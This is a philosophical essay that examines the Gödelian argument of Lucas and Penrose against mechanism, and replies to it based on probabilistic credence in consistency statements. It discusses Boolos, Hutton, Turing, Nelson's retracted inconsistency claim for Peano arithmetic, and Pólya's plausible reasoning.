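# Probabilistic belief about undecidable sentences as a reply to the Gödelian argument against mechanism

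## Gödel's theorem and the argument that minds are not machines

The Gödelian argument against mechanism uses a theorem of mathematical logic to conclude that no machine is equivalent to a human mind. Mechanism holds that some computing machine could do whatever the mind does, or at least whatever it does in mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent system of axioms contains enough arithmetic and a program can check its proofs, then some true sentence about the whole numbers cannot be proved in that system. Anti-mechanists add that people can recognise that this sentence is true, and infer that people are not machines. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas gave the argument its classic form in 1961, and the mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose took it up again in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

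Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, finds the argument in a 1941 paper by the logician Emil Post, who claimed to have had the idea as early as 1924. The idea is that for any machine we build, we can prove a theorem that it does not prove. Post then decided that "man is not a machine" does not follow from this, and most logicians since have agreed. They usually object that the sentence the machine does not prove is true only if the machine's axioms are consistent, and for an arbitrary machine it may be that nobody knows whether they are.

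Another reply appeals to probability. People hold beliefs, with varying confidence, about mathematical sentences they cannot prove, and a machine could do the same. If a person and a machine both regard a sentence as very probably true, and neither claims to have proved it, then a theorem about proof does not obviously establish a difference between them. Whether this reply works depends on how the reasoner forms and reports its beliefs, and on exactly what Gödel proved.

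### The two incompleteness theorems

A formal system, or theory, consists of axioms and rules of inference for which a program can check whether a purported proof is valid. The standard one for the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic (PA). Its axioms include the statement that zero is not the successor of any number, equations that fix addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction, by which every number has a property if zero has it and n+1 has it whenever n does. Because a program can check proofs, it can also list the theorems, by running through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and printing the last line of each string that is a proof. Logicians call a set that a program can list computably enumerable. The listing never ends, so someone waiting for a sentence that is not a theorem may never learn that it will not appear.

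A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if it proves only true sentences. It is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence in its language. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, notes that Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms. Arithmetic has no complete set of axioms that is also consistent and checkable by a program.

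Let T be any theory that includes PA. Gödel numbered the sentences and the finite sequences of sentences, so that a statement about proofs becomes a statement about numbers. "The number p codes a proof in T of the sentence with number s" is then an arithmetical relation. A program can check it, and T can reproduce the check step by step. With a further device for building sentences that refer to their own number, he obtained a sentence G for which

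T proves: G if and only if G has no proof in T.

The Gödel sentence G of T is the claim that T does not prove G. If T proved G, some number would code the proof. T would prove that this number codes a proof of G, and so would prove that G has a proof. In T, that is equivalent to the negation of G, so T would be inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

Suppose instead that T refuted G, which means proving that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, no number does, and T can prove this for each number individually. T would then have proved a false existence claim, but it could still be consistent, because no finite proof can combine the infinitely many individual results. To show that T does not refute G, Gödel therefore had to assume slightly more than consistency, namely that T proves no false existence claims of this checkable kind. Barkley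 Rosser later found a different sentence that T neither proves nor refutes as long as T is consistent. Logicians call such a sentence undecidable in T, or independent of T.

Con(T) is the arithmetical sentence that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in T. The reasoning from the consistency of T to the unprovability of G uses only elementary facts about finite strings of symbols, and T is strong enough to carry it out. Hence

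T proves: if Con(T), then G.

The converse is easier. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including G, so if G has no proof then T is consistent, and T can prove this too. As Raatikainen notes in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (2020), T proves that G is equivalent to the consistency statement Con(T). Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows, because if a consistent T proved Con(T), it would also prove G, which a consistent T cannot do.

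Talk about "standing outside the system" can obscure the fact that every step a person can take in Gödel's proof can also be carried out in a theory. Computers have also verified the theorems, in a line of work that *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) traces back to Shankar in 1986. T lacks only the premise Con(T), and a person who declares G true has got that premise from somewhere, sometimes from a stronger theory. Second-order arithmetic, which deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers, proves Con(PA), third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and so on, but none of these theories proves its own consistency.

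Con(T) is a Π1 sentence, a claim that every natural number has a property which a program can check number by number. Here the property is that the number does not code a proof of a contradiction in T. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has the same form. One counterexample would refute such a claim, but no finite run of successful checks would prove it, which will matter for what could count as evidence about Con(T). Krajewski points out that Con(T) can even be rewritten as the statement that a particular polynomial equation has no whole-number solution.

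If a Π1 sentence is false, it has a counterexample, which PA can verify by a finite calculation. So PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, and any Π1 sentence that PA cannot refute is true. Goldbach's conjecture is a Π1 sentence, so if we learned that it is undecidable in PA, we would know that it is true.

### The argument of Lucas and Penrose

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, was responding to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. His aim, he recalled in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (2003), was to show that minds are not Turing machines, the idealised computers with unlimited time and memory that Turing had defined in the 1930s. Krajewski divides the reasoning into four steps, which run roughly like this:

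1. A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and of built-in assumptions. Write these down as rules and axioms, and the sentences that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of a formal system S.

2. A machine that is to match a mind must be able to produce truths of arithmetic, so S contains arithmetic. S must also be consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything, and a mind does not assert everything.

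3. By Gödel's theorem S has a Gödel sentence G that it does not prove. The machine never produces G as true.

4. We can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. We can do something that the machine cannot, so we are not that machine. Nothing in the argument depended on which machine it was.

Lucas anticipated several replies and tried to answer them. An engineer could add G to the machine's axioms, but that makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. The engineer could also program the machine to keep adding Gödel sentences without end. A finite rule still generates the additions, so the enlarged system is still a formal system and Gödel's construction applies again. Turing had objected in 1950 that beating one machine is a petty triumph, since nobody beats all machines at once. Lucas answered that the mechanist claims some particular machine is equivalent to the mind, so one difference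 is enough to refute the claim, whether or not the mind is superior. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming a machine.

Penrose's conclusion is more guarded. As Koellner quotes him, mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm in order to ascertain mathematical truth." By including "knowably," Penrose concedes that they might be using an algorithm whose soundness nobody can know. He nevertheless argues that thought is not computation at all, and in the 1994 book he extends the argument to robots that make mistakes.

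*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists the argument among the objections to digital consciousness and restates it through Gödel's second theorem: no sufficiently expressive formal system can prove its own consistency, yet insightful people can intuit the consistency of many such systems, and so know something that the system cannot. This version relies mostly on the claim that people can intuit consistency. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) summarises the same argument and gives as a core objection that people cannot be certain their own reasoning is sound either. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) dismisses the argument more boldly, contending that PA can verify its own consistency in a sense other than Con(PA), and that the supposed blind spot of machines disappears. But it grants that PA does not prove Con(PA), and an anti-mechanist needs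 only that and the claim that people know Con(PA) to be true.

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. Anyone who perceives with mathematical certainty that all of a system's axioms and rules are correct also knows that the system is consistent, which the system itself does not prove. This still allows for a machine that matches human mathematics, as long as no human can know with certainty that the machine is correct. The logician Haim Gaifman later made this limit on self-knowledge central to his diagnosis of the argument. Koellner reports a theorem of William Reinhardt that makes the possibility of such a machine precise. Reinhardt laid down axioms for proof in a formal system, for truth, and for what an idealised mind can prove. He showed that they are consistent with the hypothesis that the mind's mathematical output is that of some Turing machine, so nobody can refute the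 hypothesis from those axioms.

The gap in Lucas's argument has been known for a long time, and probabilities aren't needed to show that he fell short of a proof. The probabilistic reply adds a positive account of the attitude that people, and perhaps machines, have towards a Gödel sentence.

### Assertion, knowledge and credence

One of the two premises the reply attacks is that the machine's output is a set of assertions. Lucas says the machine produces formulas "as being true", Krajewski imagines a green light that comes on beside each of them, and Penrose uses a star. The argument needs some such marker because a machine's raw output is only symbols. Raatikainen calls talk of "the Gödel sentence of the machine" nonsense, strictly speaking, because the same machine corresponds to different theories, or to none, depending on how sentences are coded as numbers. Even with the coding fixed,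 a machine that assigned every sentence a number between 0 and 1 would not sort sentences into asserted and not asserted. It would give the logician a set of theorems only if someone chose a threshold and counted every sentence with a higher number as asserted.

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that a sentence is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A woman who wonders on her way to work whether she locked the front door may have a credence of 0.95 that she did. Nothing about the door is random, since it is already locked or unlocked, and her credence describes her state of information. The same is true of credences in mathematical sentences. If someone's credences obey the laws of probability, with 1 for everything that T proves and 0 for everything that T refutes, T does not require either value for an undecidable sentence. But because T proves that its Gödel sentence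 G is equivalent to Con(T), the two must receive the same credence. Someone who is 99 per cent confident that PA is consistent should therefore be 99 per cent confident of its Gödel sentence.

The other premise is that people know that the Gödel sentence is true and the machine does not. Lucas admits that what we can formally prove is conditional on the system's consistency, and that there is no absolute proof of that consistency. He settles for a system of arithmetic "which to the best of our knowledge and belief is consistent", while maintaining that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency. If that is the human standard, a machine with a high credence in Con(T) seems to come close to meeting it. Raatikainen adds that our confidence in consistency is a matter of degree, and declines from weak arithmetics to the strongest set theories. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's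 *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Hutton argued in 1976 that the probability of our being inconsistent is above zero, so a flat claim to consistency amounts to a claim to infallibility.

Lucas had met a similar reply to the probabilistic one before he published his argument. Carl Hempel and Hartley Rogers had argued that a fair model of the mind should be able to make non-deductive inferences. Rogers proposed a machine that considers sentences it has neither proved nor refuted, sometimes adds one to its axioms, and drops it again if it leads to a contradiction. Lucas replied with a dilemma. If the machine chooses its new axioms at random, it may well choose the negation of the Gödel sentence, and it is a poor imitation of intelligence in any case. If it chooses them by a rule, that rule is part of the machine's description, and Gödel's construction applies to the machine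 with that rule included.

The second half of the dilemma is sound for a machine whose list of accepted sentences only grows, but it is less secure if the machine may also retract sentences. Consider a machine that starts by accepting every Π1 sentence and drops one only when it finds a numerical counterexample. The sentences it keeps permanently are exactly the true Π1 sentences, including Con(PA) and the Gödel sentence of PA, and no program can list that set. Gödel's theorem in the form that Lucas cites covers only computably enumerable additions, so it does not apply to this set. However, the machine never indicates which of its current beliefs are permanent, and at any moment many of them may be false. It also accepts sentences far too readily to resemble a mathematician, who wants some reason before believing a conjecture.

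The idea of tolerating some errors goes back to Turing (1947), a lecture to the London Mathematical Society published as *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine*. Turing considered the objection that, for certain logical systems, no machine can sort the provable formulas from the unprovable ones. A machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer, whereas a mathematician would look for new methods and ought to reach a decision eventually. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. It could be allowed to give an occasional wrong answer instead of none, since mathematicians also make mistakes when they try new techniques. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." He thought the theorems come close to proving this but don't address how intelligent a fallible machine may be.

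A year later, in the report *Intelligent Machinery* (1948), Turing applied the point to Gödel by name and illustrated it with a story about the young Gauss. Asked at school to add 15, 18, 21 and so on up to 54, Gauss wrote down 483 at once, presumably using the formula for evenly spaced numbers. Turing then imagined another sum in which one term is 112 where the pattern requires 111. The same ability that made Gauss quick might lead him to use the formula again and get the wrong answer, a mistake that a duller child adding term by term would avoid.

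Turing did not mention credences in these passages. His fallible machine still gives definite answers, some of them false, and a person could ask whether the list of its answers has its own Gödel sentence. A reasoner that reports a probability of 0.9 for a sentence that turns out to be false has not asserted a falsehood in the same way. The later probabilistic reply takes from Turing the view that intelligence does not require certainty.

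Much then depends on whether Gödel's theorem applies to the reasoner and whether the reasoner matches what people do. The theorem needs a consistent, computably enumerable set of sentences that includes enough arithmetic, and a reasoner that deals in credences may or may not supply one. A device that asserts nothing escapes the theorem, but it does not model a mathematician, because people call some unproved sentences true and others merely likely, and they change their minds for reasons.

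The anti-mechanist could try to rebuild the argument against a machine with credences. Gödel's construction is one instance of a diagonal argument, which uses a description of a system to build a case on which that system must fail. The natural attempt here is a sentence about the machine's own credences, such as one that is true exactly when the machine gives it a credence below one half. Escaping Gödel's original theorem does not protect the machine from such a sentence. But the anti-mechanist would still have to show that a person does any better with a sentence about her own credences.

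## The logician who sees that a Gödel sentence is true

Anti-mechanists often say that someone who has followed Gödel's proof can "see" that the Gödel sentence is true. "See" can mean three different things here. A logician may derive the Gödel sentence of a theory T from the assumption that T is consistent, Con(T). She may prove Con(T) using principles that T lacks. Or she may believe Con(T) without a proof that would convince someone who doubted it. Machines can do the first two. So if seeing separates people from machines, people must be able to rightly believe Con(T) in some way that machines cannot.

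### Deriving the sentence and proving consistency

The derivation needs nothing beyond T, since T proves that if Con(T), then G. A person does not get further by understanding that G means "G has no proof" and inferring from G's unprovability that G is true. Gödel reasoned this way in the informal introduction to his 1931 paper, but *On the Arithmetical Truth of Self-Referential Sentences* (Salehi and Lajevardi, 2016) shows that the pattern of inference is invalid.

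Their counterexample starts from PA and adds the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, the new theory S is consistent too, by the second incompleteness theorem, although S proves that S is inconsistent and hence that every sentence has a proof in S. S refutes, for example, the false sentence "every number is less than 5", and it also refutes the claim that this sentence has no proof in S. Any theory proves that two sentences it refutes are equivalent, so S proves that every number is less than 5 if and only if that sentence has no proof in S. This equivalence doesn't hold for the actual numbers, because the sentence is false and has no proof in S. With a Gödel sentence of PA, the equivalence also holds for the actual numbers, and Salehi and Lajevardi prove that in that case the sentence is true exactly when the theory is consistent. A logician who understands the sentence therefore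 still has to determine whether the theory is consistent.

The philosopher Michael Dummett suggested in 1963 that the logician could get to G through its instances, an idea set out in *Gödelian sentences and semantic arguments* (Sandu 2020). G is the claim that no number codes a proof of G. T proves this for 0, for 1, for 2 and so on, and a person who understands what the natural numbers are can pass from all these instances to the general claim. But nobody checks infinitely many instances. The logician is confident that they all hold only because she believes that T is consistent and therefore does not prove G.

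There are, however, proofs of Con(PA). *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (Chow 2018) gives the standard one. The natural numbers satisfy all the axioms of PA, and nothing can both have a property and lack it, so no contradiction follows from the axioms. This proof works in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and in much weaker theories. Sandu describes a version that adds to PA only the word "true", with axioms such as "the negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true", and extends induction to properties defined with the new word. The enlarged theory proves, by induction on the length of proofs, that every theorem of PA is true. It also proves that "0 is not equal to 0" is not true, so that sentence is not a theorem of PA, and PA is therefore consistent.

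Gerhard Gentzen found a different kind of proof of Con(PA) in the 1930s. He used an arithmetic weaker than PA together with one extra principle. In Chow's presentation, this principle says that a sequence of finite lists nested inside one another cannot keep getting smaller for ever under a certain ordering. The resulting theory is neither stronger nor weaker than PA, so a proof of Con(PA) need not assume everything in PA and more. It is less clear whether Gentzen's proof would persuade someone who doubts PA. Wright (1994), in *About "The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Theorem"*, is sceptical, because anyone who understands the ordering already relies on an ordinary understanding of the series of natural numbers.

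A computer can check all these proofs, and a program that lists the theorems of any one of these theories will eventually print Con(PA). None of these theories proves its own consistency. Chow adds that even without Gödel's theorem, every consistency proof assumes something, and a doubter can demand a proof of that assumption. A theory that proved its own consistency would not reassure anyone who already distrusted it, so at some point the logician has to believe without a further proof.

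### Putnam and Boolos

Hilary Putnam made the classic objection to the Gödelian argument in 1960, in a passage that Wright quotes. Suppose a Turing machine T can prove exactly the mathematical statements that Putnam can prove. Putnam can use Gödel's technique to find a sentence U and prove that if T is consistent, then U is true. But T can prove this conditional too. If T is consistent, it cannot prove U, and neither can Putnam unless he can prove that T is consistent, which he considers "unlikely if T is very complicated."

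An anti-mechanist could answer that we know the theory is consistent even where we can't prove it. In his summary of *The Emperor's New Mind* for *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Penrose (1990) claims that people must see that a mathematical argument is correct before it convinces them, and that this seeing is not algorithmic. The logician George Boolos replied in the same journal with *On "seeing" the truth of the Gödel sentence*. He grants for the sake of argument that we can see that PA proves no falsehoods, and therefore that its Gödel sentence is true. But he denies that we can see this for ZF, a set theory in which mathematicians can represent almost all of mathematics.

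Boolos could safely grant the case of PA because PA is not a serious candidate for the machine in Penrose's argument. Mathematicians prove many things that PA does not, so a machine that matches them would need something more like ZF. The anti-mechanist has to see that this stronger theory is consistent.

To show that we can't, Boolos tells a story that he says is true. A distinguished set theorist, J, sent another, M, a purported proof that ZF becomes inconsistent if one adds the axiom that a measurable cardinal (a very large kind of infinite number) exists. M, who liked the enlarged theory and feared that J had refuted it, found the mistake on about page 39. While he was reading, M may well have been reasonably confident that there was a mistake, but in Boolos's view he did not yet know it. Boolos then asks how we know that nobody will prove ZF itself inconsistent, perhaps by discovering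 a million-page derivation of "0 = 1" in two hundred years.

Penrose rejects this modesty. He argues that mathematicians do not follow obscure rules they can never hope to understand, because in principle they can reduce each step of a proof to something simple and obvious, and they quickly convince one another. Boolos replies that quick agreement about a new theorem may show only that it follows from the rest of accepted mathematics. The reduction also leads back to axioms, and no axiom of set theory is as compelling as "x + 0 = x". Jeremy Butterfield, another commentator in the same issue, notes that a program could be too complex for anyone to survey and still produce proofs that meet the highest standards of rigour. David Chalmers finds nothing paradoxical in this. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* he argues that a formal system that captured our reasoning might be as complex as the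 brain, and that we have no reason to expect to recognise the consistency of every system we are shown.

Boolos says that we may hope or believe that ZF is consistent, but he attaches no number to the belief. M's "reasonably confident" is nevertheless a degree of confidence, and M acted on it sensibly when he expected a mistake but still read 39 pages to find it.

### Theories that turned out to be inconsistent

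Boolos compares our position with Gottlob Frege's in May 1902. Frege had published the first volume of his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* in 1893. One of his axioms implied that for every property there is a set of exactly the things that have it. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it was not.

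Other leading logicians have had the same experience. Alonzo Church published a system of logic based on functions in 1932, and his students Stephen Kleene and Barkley Rosser published a proof of its inconsistency in 1935. In 1942, Rosser showed that the system of W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic*, published in 1940, was also inconsistent by deriving an old paradox about the series of all ordinal numbers. Per Martin-Löf's type theory of 1971 contained a type of all types, including itself, and Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from this idea in 1972. In the late 1960s, William Reinhardt, who also proved the theorem about minds and Turing machines that Koellner reports, proposed an infinite number so large that one could map the universe of sets into itself, moving some sets, without changing any truth about them. Kenneth Kunen refuted the proposal in 1971. His proof uses the axiom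 of choice, and it is still unknown whether such numbers could exist without that axiom.

So expert logicians can accept the axioms of an inconsistent system, which shows that their judgment of axioms is fallible. That judgment may still be a decent guide. After Russell's letter, Frege admitted that the axiom responsible for the contradiction had never seemed as evident as the others. If he had assigned a credence to each axiom in 1893, he would presumably have given that one the lowest.

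These failures are reasonable grounds for caution about a strong theory proposed last year, but they don't show that PA has a substantial chance of being inconsistent. The list leaves out the systems from the same decades that nobody has broken. Each contradiction was found within ten years, usually within four, whereas mathematicians have worked with Peano's axioms since the 1880s. The failed systems were also much broader in scope. Most had a principle that covered everything of some kind at once: a set for every property, a type of all types, a map of the entire universe of sets. PA deals only with numbers, and its induction principle doesn't introduce new objects. Finally, if ZFC is consistent then so is PA, because ZFC proves Con(PA) and could refute it by a finite calculation if it were false. Anyone with coherent credences must therefore be at least as confident that PA is consistent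 as that ZFC is.

A system's long survival without a known contradiction is evidence that it is consistent, but logicians disagree about how strong that evidence is. Hartry Field, as Wright quotes him, says that people believe set theory is consistent largely because otherwise someone would probably have found a contradiction by now. Wright asks where this probability comes from, since nobody has an independent list of consistent systems to compare with the ones that have merely survived. The dates above partly answer his question, because they suggest that people tend to find contradictions early. But this sample is biased, because it would not include a contradiction that takes a million pages to derive.

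### Nelson's claim about Peano arithmetic

In September 2011 Edward Nelson, a mathematician at Princeton, announced that he could prove PA inconsistent, along with a small part of a much weaker arithmetic. The mathematician John Baez reported the claim on 27 September, and Nelson argued about it with Terence Tao in the comments. Baez (2011) explains in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* that Nelson had long doubted the principle of induction. A short expression built from repeated exponentials can stand for a number too large for anyone to write out. Nelson thought it was circular to show that such an expression reduces to an ordinary numeral, because one has to apply certain rules enough times, and one can state how many times only by using another expression of the same sort.

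His proof relied on Gregory Chaitin's theorem about the complexity of a number, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. For any consistent theory, there is a bound L such that the theory never proves that any particular number has complexity greater than L. A program could search the theory's proofs for one that ends "the complexity of this number exceeds L" and then print that number. If the program were shorter than L, the number it printed would have complexity below L. The theory could verify this, so it would contradict itself. The theorem therefore works only if L exceeds the length of a program that checks proofs in that theory.

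Tao objected that Nelson was applying the theorem to many restricted versions of a theory, each allowing only proofs up to a certain complexity, while using the value of L for the unrestricted theory. A program that checks proofs in a restricted version has to include a description of the restriction, so it may need to be longer. Nelson's argument needed more than 2^L different restrictions, and there are too few short descriptions to cover them all. Nelson answered on 28 September that he used the proof checker for the full theory. Tao replied the next day that the program might then find a proof more complex than the restriction allows, and that no contradiction follows unless one already knows that the full theory is consistent.

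On 1 October Nelson wrote that Tao was right and withdrew his claim. In *inconsistency of P*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Nelson (2011) also credited Daniel Tausk, who had found the error independently, and added that the consistency of PA "remains an open problem." Two days later, Raatikainen (2011) wrote to the same list that he was not convinced Tao and Tausk had found the true flaw, because some of their claims about Chaitin's theorem seemed false to him. Nelson resumed work on the project the next day, according to Sarah Jones Nelson's introduction to his unfinished book, *Elements* (Nelson 2015). He never completed a proof. *Formalism 25* (2025) objects to the common description of Nelson as believing that PA is inconsistent, and says that he *suspected* it, except when he thought he had a proof.

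The episode shows how mathematicians treat the consistency of PA when someone they respect challenges it. Baez called the claim a long shot. Tao read the outline to work out where the error would be, and joked that the faster-than-light neutrinos physicists had reported that month would be confirmed first. In the web forum thread *Edward Nelson claims proof of inconsistency in Peano Arithmetic*, one reader concluded that his estimate of the probability that PA is consistent had, if anything, gone up, since Nelson had tried very hard to find a contradiction and failed. The increase should be tiny. If the reader's doubt was one in ten thousand, and Nelson had a 10 per cent chance of finding a contradiction if one existed, the doubt would shrink to about nine in a hundred thousand.

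Someone who holds that we know PA to be consistent could reply that a teacher who receives a "proof" that 1 = 2 also reads it to find the mistake, without ever doubting that 1 is not 2. But the cases would differ if no mistake turned up, because the teacher would keep looking indefinitely. Tao allowed that a clever trick might get around the obstacle he had found, though he plainly didn't expect one. That suggests his credence in PA's consistency was very close to 1, but slightly below it.

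### Whether the axioms are known to be true

Many logicians would say that talk of credences makes the consistency of PA sound more doubtful than it is. The axioms of PA are true of the natural numbers, and the rules of logic lead only from truths to truths. Every theorem is therefore true, and since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, PA is consistent. Dummett relied on this argument when he said that we can recognise the truth of the Gödel sentence for any intuitively correct system of arithmetic. Sandu quotes the philosopher Stewart Shapiro, who imagines a student who believes his teacher's word that PA is consistent but wants to know why. The teacher gives the argument about true axioms, and Shapiro thinks there is no better explanation.

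By ordinary mathematical standards this is a proof. Chow compares it to showing that the axioms for a kind of algebraic structure are consistent by pointing out that the complex numbers satisfy them. He says that if we regard mathematically proved statements as definitively established, then the consistency of PA is definitively established. The argument doesn't require believing that infinite sets exist independently of us. Chow mentions the logician Solomon Feferman, who rejected that view and was still completely convinced that the natural numbers satisfy PA's axioms.

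Wright doubts that the argument can do everything Dummett wanted. He calls a proof *suasive* if someone undecided about its conclusion could reasonably accept its premises and be led by them to the conclusion. Someone undecided about Con(PA) is unlikely to grant that all the axioms of PA are true, so the argument is not suasive. Wright also points out that logicians could have given the same argument for naive set theory before they knew it was inconsistent. In May 1902, Frege could have said that his axioms were true and his rules preserved truth.

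In terms of credence, let A be the claim that all the axioms of PA are true and its rules preserve truth. Since A implies Con(PA), a coherent person's credence in Con(PA) must be at least as high as her credence in A:

credence in Con(PA) ≥ credence in A.

If she is 99.9 per cent sure of A, she must be at least 99.9 per cent sure that PA is consistent. Her credence in Con(PA) may be higher still, because a consistent theory can have false theorems. For example, PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent is such a theory. The argument can therefore make her certain of Con(PA) only if she is already certain of the axioms. It can still raise the credence of someone who had never noticed that the truth of the axioms implies their consistency.

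A few able mathematicians have doubted A. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for every property definable in its language, and A requires all of them to be true. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medalist, said in a 2010 lecture that he seriously suspected that someone might one day find a contradiction in PA. Chow reports that one of Voevodsky's reasons was that for some properties definable in PA, no program can decide which numbers have them, and a doubter may wonder whether such a definition picks out a meaningful property at all. Wright describes the remaining worry as one about "tricksy" predicates whose use in an induction might lead to a contradiction. These doubts don't come close to making the inconsistency of PA likely, but they mean that understanding the axioms doesn't automatically make someone certain of A.

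Confidence in theorems can also support confidence in axioms. The 2011 blog post *what if peano is inconsistent* defends believing Fermat's little theorem, a basic result about prime numbers, even if PA turned out to be inconsistent, because encryption software uses the theorem millions of times a day and a failure would have been noticed. Such results give someone a reason to trust the axioms that doesn't depend on finding them self-evident.

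Another argument for the side of knowledge is what Wright calls the Simple Argument. Whenever we accept the conclusion of a proof in PA, we take for granted that the axioms it uses are true. If we are entitled to do so, we are just as entitled to assert Con(PA), which follows from the same assumption. It would be odd to say that we know the theorems but only guess that they are consistent. Wright is unsure that this works. He says that a proof from true axioms demonstrates its conclusion, but a proof that the Gödel sentence holds *if* the axioms are true does not demonstrate the Gödel sentence. He also asks why we should stop at the truth of the axioms, since we also take for granted that our memory and reasoning worked while we were reading the proof.

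I̶t̶ seems fair to grant the anti-mechanist that people know PA to be consistent, in whatever sense they know its theorems.

But a program that treats the axioms of PA as true can follow the same argument, in the enlarged theory that Sandu describes, and accept Con(PA) as confidently as it accepts the axioms. Lucas would answer that the program now embodies a stronger theory with a new Gödel sentence. To accept that sentence, the logician has to trust the stronger theory too, and she has less reason for confidence at each further stage. Once the theory is strong enough to match what mathematicians actually prove, she has reached Boolos's case, where even experts only hope or believe that the theory is consistent.

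### Hutton and Lucas on the consistency of a mind

Lucas must also claim that the mind is consistent, because the machine in his argument is supposed to represent a whole mind. If the mind is inconsistent, an inconsistent machine might represent it, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems. In the article *This Gödel is killing me*, first printed in 1976, Hutton (2003) tried to calculate how likely a mind is to be consistent.

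Hutton imagined a mind that faces n independent propositions and their negations, and accepts some of these 2n sentences as axioms. For each proposition the mind can accept it, accept its negation, accept neither or accept both, and only accepting both is a contradiction. Leaving out the mind that accepts nothing at all, there are 4^n − 1 possible sets of axioms, of which 3^n − 1 are consistent. With two propositions, 8 of the 15 sets are consistent. If a mind is equally likely to accept any of the sets, then

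probability of consistency = (3^n − 1) / (4^n − 1),

which is close to (3/4)^n. With more than 16 propositions, the mind is inconsistent with a probability above 0.99.

Hutton himself called the assumption of equal probabilities "patently false". In a rejoinder with the same title, published in the same issue of the journal, Lucas (2003) objected that Hutton's mind accepts each proposition without regard to what it has accepted before, whereas most people are guided by what they already believe. This is a decisive objection to Hutton's number, because a mind that never accepts the negation of something it has accepted is certain to be consistent in his model, however large n is. But the model counts only outright contradictions, and Hutton observed that real beliefs can conflict through consequences that nobody has traced. Frege, for example, did not accept a sentence together with its negation,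 and Russell had to derive the contradiction from Frege's axioms.

Hutton's other argument doesn't depend on the model. Let C be the claim that I am consistent, and F some evidence against it. By Bayes' theorem,

P(C given F) = P(C) × P(F given C) / P(F).

If P(C) is exactly 1, then P(F given C) equals P(F), and P(C given F) is also 1. So a person who is certain of her own consistency will remain certain whatever she learns. Hutton thought that no rational person should be in this position, and concluded that he did not know whether he was consistent.

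Lucas doubted that Bayes' theorem applies to a single claim like C, but his main reply was that knowledge does not require certainty of this kind. He says he knows the time of the next train if he has looked it up in the timetable, even though the train may have derailed. He also says he knows that Mr Hutton exists, though the editor could persuade him that the name was a pseudonym. In his view, someone who claims knowledge gives others a responsible guarantee, backed by adequate reasons.

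Lucas repeated his original point that people do not affirm everything, which he took as evidence that minds are consistent. He added that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all, much as we assume that the future will resemble the past. Wright considers a similar idea, taken from Wittgenstein, that we may be justified in trusting arithmetic without having done anything to earn the justification.

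People do not affirm everything, so they are not machines that assert every consequence of an inconsistent set of axioms, but their beliefs may still be inconsistent. After Russell wrote to Frege that his axioms led to a contradiction, Frege stopped trusting one of them rather than asserting everything that followed, such as 2 + 2 = 5. A machine that lowers its confidence in an axiom when the axiom leads to a contradiction would do the same. If people may assume their own consistency because they could not think without doing so, the designer of a reasoning machine can build the same assumption into it.

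Lucas's account of knowledge creates a more serious difficulty for his own argument. It allows him to say he knows that PA is consistent, and perhaps that he himself is, while admitting that he could be wrong. But a machine that has good reasons for a high credence in Con(PA), and would lower it if someone produced a contradiction, meets the standard he sets for a person who knows the time of a train. Gödel also allowed that people might know with empirical, though not mathematical, certainty that a rule producing their mathematics is correct. Penrose later tried to restore a stricter standard by speaking of "unassailable" beliefs.

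## Pólya's mathematician, who weighs evidence for unproved statements

Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a statement long before anyone proves it. George Pólya's *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954) describes these reasons. His mathematician raises or lowers her confidence in a conjecture as results come in, much as a physicist does with a hypothesis. If she can treat the consistency of a theory T the same way, she can have a well-founded credence in Con(T) without a proof or any special faculty of insight.

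### The patterns of plausible inference

One of Pólya's main examples is Leonhard Euler's work in the 1730s on the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, for which nobody had an exact value. A polynomial is a product of factors, one for each of its roots. Euler treated the function (sin x)/x as if it were a polynomial with infinitely many roots, multiplied out the factors, and compared the result with the known series for the sine. This gave π²/6 for the sum. No rule of the time justified extending the method from finitely many roots to infinitely many. But π²/6 agreed with the value Euler had already calculated for the sum, 1.644934. The same method gave a series for π/4 that Leibniz had found in another way, and Euler trusted his result before he could prove it properly.

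Pólya had published the underlying pattern in *Preliminary remarks on a logic of plausible inference* (1949), where he argued that procedures familiar from the experimental sciences also work for purely mathematical questions:

A implies B.
B is true.
So A is more credible.

This inference would be a fallacy if it were a deduction, as Paseau (2023) points out in *Non-deductive Justification in Mathematics*, but its conclusion is only that A has gained some support. A gains more if the verified consequences are many and varied, or if they come close to A itself. In Pólya's other patterns, a surprising consequence supports A more than an expected one. A also becomes more credible when an analogous statement turns out to be true, or when someone refutes a rival incompatible with A.

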